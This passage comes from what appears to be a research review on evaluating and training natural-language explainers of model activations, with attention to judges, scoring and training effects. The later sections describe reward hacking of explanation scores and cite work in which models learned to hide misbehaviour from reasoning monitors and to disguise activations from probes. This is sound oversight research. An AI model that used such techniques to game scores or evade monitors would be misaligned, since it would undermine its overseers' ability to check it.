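An average looks like a compromise between two qualities, but the balance depends on which texts are in the comparison. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, show this for MQM, which they divide into adequacy errors and fluency errors. Let σ_a² be the variance of the adequacy scores across the systems and σ_f² that of the fluency scores. They define the balance as

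β = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_f²)

The closer β is to 1, the more adequacy determines the ranking. β differs a lot between WMT datasets because each contains a different selection of systems. For two texts, β is the squared adequacy gap divided by the sum of the squared adequacy and fluency gaps. The clumsy and wrong-city explanations differ by 0.33 in adequacy and 0.75 in fluency, so β is 0.33² / (0.33² + 0.75²) = 0.16. Fluency therefore mostly determines how the average ranks these two explanations, even though the average gives both qualities equal weight.

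Scores can also favor adequacy. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) reports that most translation metrics lean towards adequacy, as do WMT's tests of metrics. If one verbalizer writes all the explanations in the same polished style, their fluency will hardly vary, and an average of fluency and adequacy will rank them mainly by adequacy. The average is most misleading when comparing versions of a verbalizer, because writing quality can fall during training while the explanations become more adequate.

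Shayegh and Kazemi's solution is to choose β deliberately and give the systems different weights to reach it. A minimum requirement is simpler and has a precedent in Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*. They prove that almost no translation system can be both as accurate as possible and perfectly natural, and define the best accuracy A that a system can reach if its naturalness is at least N:

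A(N) = highest accuracy among systems with naturalness ≥ N

A(N) never rises as N rises. Their example is translating the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" into English. "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but loses the fact that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. They also point out that a system could be perfectly natural by ignoring its input and producing random sentences of good English. Their theory treats naturalness as a property of a system's whole output, so setting a minimum naturalness for each explanation is an adaptation of the theory.

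A minimum that is too high brings back the original problem. If the treaty example required a mark of 3, the clumsy explanation would fail and the one with the wrong city would win again. The minimum is meant to ensure that people can understand the text, and a direct test would do this better than a mark for style. Two readers could independently list an explanation's claims, and the explanation would pass if their lists agreed.

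Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, use pass-or-fail requirements to judge explanations of answers to tasks such as reading comprehension. They assess language and content separately, and an explanation that fails any basic requirement counts as bad however well it does on the rest. The language-model explanations they tested usually failed for wordiness and rarely for word choice or cohesion. A language requirement would probably reject few NLA explanations too. They deliberately left fidelity to the model's internal workings out of the rubric, so it cannot replace the checks on content.

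### Text that avoids error by saying little

The vague explanation has perfect precision, so a score based only on false claims would rank it as high as a complete and correct one. MQM avoids this because annotators can see the source and mark omissions. Annotators cannot see what an explanation of an activation leaves out, so the scheme needs questions to measure coverage. The vague explanation then gets zero for coverage, which makes its content score zero as well.

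A verbalizer could also raise its precision by adding safe statements. "The text is in English" is true of most of the texts it is likely to explain. The weights of 1 and 2 only partly prevent this. A better weight would depend on how often the same claim is true of other texts:

weight of a claim = −log₂(share of other texts for which it is true)

Suppose that one passage in 100 concerns European diplomatic history, and one in 10,000 concerns a treaty signed in Vienna. The first claim would have a weight of 6.6 and the second 13.3, while a claim true of every text would have a weight of zero. Researchers could estimate these shares by checking each claim against a random sample of passages. Rare claims would require checking many passages, and the rarest would not be true of any passage in the sample.

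Even the simple weights change the score on real data. In the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for names and 24% for details. An explanation with equal numbers of each type of claim would have an expected precision of about 39% without weights and (0.64 + 2 × 0.28 + 2 × 0.24) / 5, or about 34%, with them.

### Claims about the model's thinking

Some claims cannot be marked true or false. If the treaty explanation added "the model suspects that this is a test", no one could confirm it from the passage, and the evidence from experiments might be ambiguous. Ignoring such claims when scoring would let a verbalizer fill its text with them without lowering its score, but counting them as false would penalize the claims that auditors most want, including any that were right.

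A fair compromise is to give uncheckable claims no credit and report how much they could matter. Let U be their total weight. The true precision then lies somewhere between two limits:

T / (T + F + U) and (T + U) / (T + F + U)

For a correct treaty explanation with the extra claim about a test, T is 5, F is 0 and U is 2, so the limits are 0.71 and 1.00. If the limits for two explanations overlap widely, the evidence does not support ranking one above the other.

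Researchers can sometimes score part of a claim that they can't check in full. "The model suspects a test" implies that the model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use, which experiments can check. It also implies that this difference amounts to a belief, but Šekrst and Geld doubt that existing experiments can show this. If experiments confirm the difference, researchers can mark the first part true and the second uncheckable, so that the verbalizer gets credit only for what the evidence supports.

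### Errors by the judge

The scheme depends on whoever splits and marks the claims, usually a language model. Splitting alone can change the result. In the wrong-city explanation, a judge might treat "a treaty signed in Paris" as one false claim, giving a precision of 2/4, or 0.50. Another judge might also count "this is a passage" and "someone signed something" as true themes, which would raise precision to 5/7, or 0.71. The same judge should therefore split all the explanations in a comparison, under written rules about what counts as a claim.

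Judges also miss errors. *Beyond Prompts* tested error-marking systems on translations that experts had annotated.

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that the widely used system GEMBA-MQM found 19.9% of the errors experts had marked, and that 42.1% of the errors it marked were real. It found more of the severe errors, 39.6%. Popov and colleagues matched errors more leniently and found that automatic systems covered 33% to 44% of those their experts had marked. Human annotators with less training covered 52%, so part of the shortfall reflects how thorough the experts were.

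A judge that misses false claims makes precision look too high. Researchers can measure this by planting errors. They take explanations that they know to be correct, reverse one claim in each, and count how often the judge notices. Suppose that it catches a share r of the false claims and wrongly rejects a share k of the true ones. If it marks a share m of all claims as false, the real share is about

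(m − k) / (r − k)

With r = 0.60, k = 0.05 and m = 0.20, the real share is 0.15/0.55, or 27%. This assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as the verbalizer's own, and the AskQE results give some reason to doubt that assumption.

The same kind of edit can test the whole score, much as ACES tests translation metrics. The table assumes a judge that makes no mistakes and starts from the correct and fluent explanation "The passage describes a treaty signed in Vienna, and a year comes next."

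| Change | Average of fluency and adequacy | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replace Vienna with Paris | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Leave out the city | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Add that Napoleon signed the treaty | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The average is the same for a wrong city and a missing one, and like any ARPA-style mark it does not detect the invented signatory. The content score distinguishes all three errors. With a real judge, the differences would be smaller, and the edits would have to be as precise as those in Dingeto's audit. Otherwise, accidental changes might affect the score.

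A judge's mistakes may also cluster in particular subjects, and an average error rate would hide this. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model's judgements as the reward for training a translation system. Adequacy improved overall, but translations into a few less common languages got worse, which the developers attributed to the judge's weakness in those languages. A judge of explanations may be similarly weak in specialised subjects, so researchers should test it with planted errors in each subject they intend to audit.

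## What happens when explainers are trained on the score

A score that ranks finished explanations fairly may stop doing so once researchers train a verbalizer to raise it. The translation model that learned to produce the same hotel review for hundreds of unrelated sentences was an extreme case. Researchers have trained explainers on reconstruction, grounding, correct answers and truth, and one has also tried changing the model being explained.

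### Longer training on reconstruction

An NLA already trains on its own score, since the verbalizer's reward is the accuracy of the rebuilt activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing followed other abilities as this training went on. They trained four versions of an NLA for Qwen3-8B, three times each, for 500 rounds, and averaged the test results over the 12 runs. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds, but then they diverged:

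| What the explanation should reveal | After round 100 |
|---|---|
| A secret word the model has learned to hide | Improved for most of training |
| A concept injected into the activations | Improved for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Stayed about level |
| The age group of a blog's author | Stayed about level |
| How the model solved a maths problem | Declined |
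| The period in which a book was written | Declined |

In the maths test, Qwen had to answer immediately, so any working took place in its activations. An explanation passed if it mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. The reconstruction reward kept rising while the pass rate fell, so anyone watching only the reward would have missed the decline.

Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations, each for different tests. Where scores stayed level, the activations may contain nothing more to report. The hint test requires predicting what the model would have answered without the hint, and Karvonen and colleagues had already found that NLAs did not help with such predictions. A blog author's age was also harder for Claude Opus 4.8 to infer from the text than a book's period.

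Where scores declined, the information can't have disappeared from the activations, because the model under study doesn't change during NLA training. It may contribute too little to reconstruction. With only 150 tokens per explanation, the verbalizer may have replaced it with something more useful to the reconstructor, such as quotations from the text. One variant, which received activations from 12 consecutive positions, quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for that variant with its full explanations. However, the quoting did not clearly hurt the variant's other scores.

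Where scores were still rising, explanations that include the information may earn a higher reward, but the verbalizer may not yet have learned to produce them. In that case, better training on the same reward should help.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that more training did not always help. When they turned verbalizers from four stages of NLA training into activation oracles, the one that had completed only the warm start sometimes did better than later ones. By contrast, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that reinforcement learning clearly helped when the verbalizer was trained on the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's. The verbalizer became better at recovering secret words from models not used in that training. Subtracting the original activations removes much of what the two models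 share, so the secret probably makes up more of what the verbalizer has to describe.

### Changing what the reconstruction rewards

Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and measured usefulness and false claims separately. To measure usefulness, they compared the right explanation with one of a closely related text that had a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" for "Alice lent Bob a book". After the warm start, the right explanation made the correct answer about two to three times as likely in a judge's estimate. Within a few hundred updates, that rose to three to 11 times. But unsupported claims and writing defects also increased. An index combining the two correlated with the FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma.

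They trace part of the problem to the reconstructor's having to commit to one activation. If activations and guesses both have length 1, the smallest average error it can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations compatible with the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right still average to zero, as all four did. The smallest possible error is 2 with or without the explanation, so the verbalizer gains nothing by giving it.

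Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now helps. The verbalizer's reward approximates how probable the activation is given the explanation, which is closer to the definition of adequacy as p(x|y). The table compares the usual reward with Flow-NLA.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy on classification questions |
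|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% |

This is a substantial improvement with little loss elsewhere, although predictions of how the model would respond got slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus. Most claims are still unsupported. Lek and colleagues point out that the new reward still depends only on predicting the activation, so it can still reward a false phrase that helps with the prediction.

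### Rewarding grounded claims

If few claims affect the reconstruction, an obvious remedy is to reward the verbalizer for claims that do. Dingeto tried this on the released Qwen NLA in two ways. In rejection sampling, the verbalizer wrote several explanations and trained on the best-scoring ones. The other method was reinforcement learning. Both used a reward that measured grounding clause by clause, and both raised it. Dingeto then repeated the audit that reverses one claim at a time. The table gives the share of grounded claims at each threshold:

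| Training | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released NLA | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 4.6% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

All of these differences are within the margin of error. Statistics on the text showed that the verbalizer had mainly restructured its sentences.

Merging clauses can raise a clause-level score without removing any false details. Suppose an explanation has three clauses: the text concerns a treaty, the treaty was signed in Paris, and Napoleon attended. If the last two are false and only the first matters to the reconstruction, one clause in three is grounded. If the verbalizer merges them into "Napoleon attended the signing of the treaty in Paris", that single clause counts as grounded because it mentions the treaty, and the score rises from 33% to 100%.

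The audit misses many grounded claims, so it could have overlooked a small improvement, but the restructuring explains why the reward rose without one. Rejection sampling can't do much if nearly all the candidates are poor. Dingeto also tested whether better ones were available by choosing the most truthful of five samples, with a second judge to check the result. This lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

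### Rewarding correct answers

Another approach is to reward text that lets a reader answer questions. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to reconstruct a short text from a single activation. A second model then used only the reconstruction to answer one question about the original text's gist and one about a detail. The researchers sampled eight reconstructions per activation and trained the first model to prefer high-scoring ones to low-scoring ones. They also tried a rule-based reward for overlap with the original's names and numbers. The table shows the effect of one round of training on Qwen3-4B, on scales from 0 to 1.

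| Reward | Gist answers | Detail answers | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Gist answers | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Detail answers | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 |
| Names and numbers | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| All three | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |

Rewarding answers improved them but made the names and numbers less accurate, even when the questions were about details. The combined reward restored most of the lost accuracy and kept most of the improvement in answers.

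Repeating the training raised scores further but also made outputs more repetitive. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score for answers rose from 0.458 to 0.608 after four rounds, while the share of highly repetitive outputs (those in which at least half the four-token sequences were repeats) rose from 0.6% to 28.4%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested this model on summaries of medical notes, a kind of text it had not trained on. The share of patients whose age it recovered to within two years fell from 49% to 27%, and its accuracy on sex fell from 96% to 70%. A reader given no text also scored 70% on sex, so the reconstructions no longer gave useful information about it. Few of the training questions were about age or sex.

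### Rewarding true claims

To reward truth directly, Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs that had finished their 500 rounds of training and trained them for 50 more with an added reward from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The judge compared each explanation with the text before the activation and four possible continuations, then rated its accuracy from 1 to 9. Vague statements added almost nothing to the rating, and claims the judge could not check did not affect it. The researchers weighted the rating to account for about half of the variation in the total reward.

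Claims about the text became more accurate, but the explanations mentioned injected concepts less often. This may be because the verbalizer had learned to make claims that the text supports, and an injected concept is in the activation but not in the text. The same training could suppress a correct report that a model has mistaken an English speaker for a Russian.

In earlier runs, the researchers penalised false claims throughout training. The explanations contained fewer false claims, apparently because they had become vaguer and more hedged. One test passage announced an event at which a Korean language programme would award Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained longer with the penalty described the passage as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

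A simple calculation shows why rewarding truth alone encourages omission. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses c points. A claim that has probability p of being true is worth, on average,

p − c(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the verbalizer should make a claim only if it is more likely than not to be true. At the rates found for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA (64% of claims about themes true and 28% of claims about names), a claim about a theme adds 0.28 points on average and a claim about a name subtracts 0.44. A verbalizer that can't tell which of its claims about names are true does best to leave them all out. If it had been making equal numbers of both kinds of claim, leaving out the names would raise its accuracy from 46% to 64% without it learning anything new about the activation.

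At that success rate, naming is worthwhile only if a true name earns more than 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6 points. But a larger reward for specifics also trains the verbalizer to guess. The verbalizer should leave out a name that the activation doesn't contain, but a truth score can't distinguish this from leaving out a name that the verbalizer could have read. Telling the two apart requires questions with known answers.

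The short final phase seems a reasonable compromise. The judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, and most other test scores held up.

### Training the model under study

All of these rewards change the explainer and leave the model under study alone. Dingeto proposes training that model so that chosen content stays easy to read from its activations. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear predictors called heads to one layer. During training, each head tries to predict a known fact from the activation, such as whether a particular word occurred in the preceding 64 tokens. The model and the heads minimise a combined loss:

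total loss = language-modelling loss + w × head loss

The weight w sets how much readability counts. The heads' errors also update the model's own parameters, so the model learns to keep the chosen facts in a form a linear probe can read.

New NLAs trained on RECAP models almost always stated the chosen content correctly in the artificial stories where private codes had appeared. Dingeto found no codes in any of the five runs. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats (units based on natural logarithms).

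Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 64 common words as the chosen content. New probes detected the words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The loss rose by 0.010 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average, but the uncertainty range, −0.015 to 0.034, includes zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

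A new verbalizer benefited less than the probes did. When it named one of the chosen words, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. But it mentioned only 29% of the chosen words that were present, and a probe that found as many would have been right about 80% of the time. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap. For this content, an auditor would do better to use the probe than the explanation.

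Readability also fades unless developers maintain it. After 250 steps of further training without the heads, the AUC had fallen to about 0.84, and after 2,000 steps it was close to the ordinary model's. Using the heads on every tenth step kept the AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. Words outside the chosen list never became easier to read. The heads also need labels, which are easy to get for words in a text but not for a hidden motive. No one has shown that RECAP works on a large model.

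### Whether a model might learn to satisfy its readers

Training a model on what its readers see may teach it to produce what they want to find. Dingeto cites research in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their misbehaviour from it. He also cites work showing that optimisation can disguise activations from monitors that read them.

One of Dingeto's failed attempts shows a simpler version of the problem. He trained the model to bring its activations closer to the NLA's reconstructions. At every strength he tried, the activations lost content that probes had been able to read, and new probes could not find it, although the model predicted text as well as before. The activations had come to match the reconstructions because the model dropped content that the NLA could not reconstruct.

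He defends RECAP by arguing that the heads learn facts from outside the model. Whether a word occurred in a passage does not depend on what a probe or verbalizer outputs, so the model can't lower the loss by misleading them. This argument is good for words but weaker for motives and beliefs, because labels for those would have to come from someone's interpretation of the model, and training would then reward the model for fitting that interpretation.

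Even accurate labels guarantee only that the model stores the content. Altering the readable content barely changed the model's behaviour, and Dingeto acknowledges that a model could compute its answers elsewhere. In that case, an auditor might read a correct record that doesn't affect the model's decisions. Developers who use such training would still need interventions and some tests that they never train on.

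### Keeping training and test scores apart

Researchers should report a different score from the one they trained on. Dingeto's clause-level reward would have looked like a success without the separate audit. Other studies separated the two less. Zhao and colleagues used the same Qwen model to provide the reward and to grade the main test, and Bazzani and Mossing used Claude Opus 4.8 both to reward true claims and to measure their accuracy, though with different instructions. Their improvements may well be real. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade a different task, identifying the intent of harmful requests, the score still rose from 0.64 to 0.77. But if a judge misses some kinds of error during training, it will miss them again during testing. A second language model may miss the same errors, as similar translation metrics do, so at least one test should work differently, for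 example by planting a fact or comparing names by a fixed rule.

The evaluator should also be new to the system it evaluates. In one RECAP run with 512 words, the heads achieved a low training loss even though new probes could recover nothing. Most of the words were absent from any given passage, so the heads had learned to predict "absent" every time. Dingeto fixed this by giving rare words more weight, but the heads' own loss would not have revealed the problem. A reconstructor that checks an NLA should be new to it for the same reason.

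Stopping early helps only if the test that decides when to stop differs enough from the reward. Zhao and colleagues chose the best training round using separate validation texts, but the validation score was much like the reward. The versions they selected for Llama and Mistral produced highly repetitive text 28% and 56% of the time, respectively. In the NLA runs by Bazzani and Mossing, stopping at round 100 would have preserved more of the maths reasoning but missed later gains on secret words. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which abilities matter most, or keep several versions for different uses.

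They also need repeated runs, because some scores, such as those on Bazzani and Mossing's test for made-up results, vary widely between runs. Using a test to choose the best of many versions also inflates the winner's score on that test, even if no one trained on it directly. Researchers should keep a final set of tests unused until they have chosen a version.
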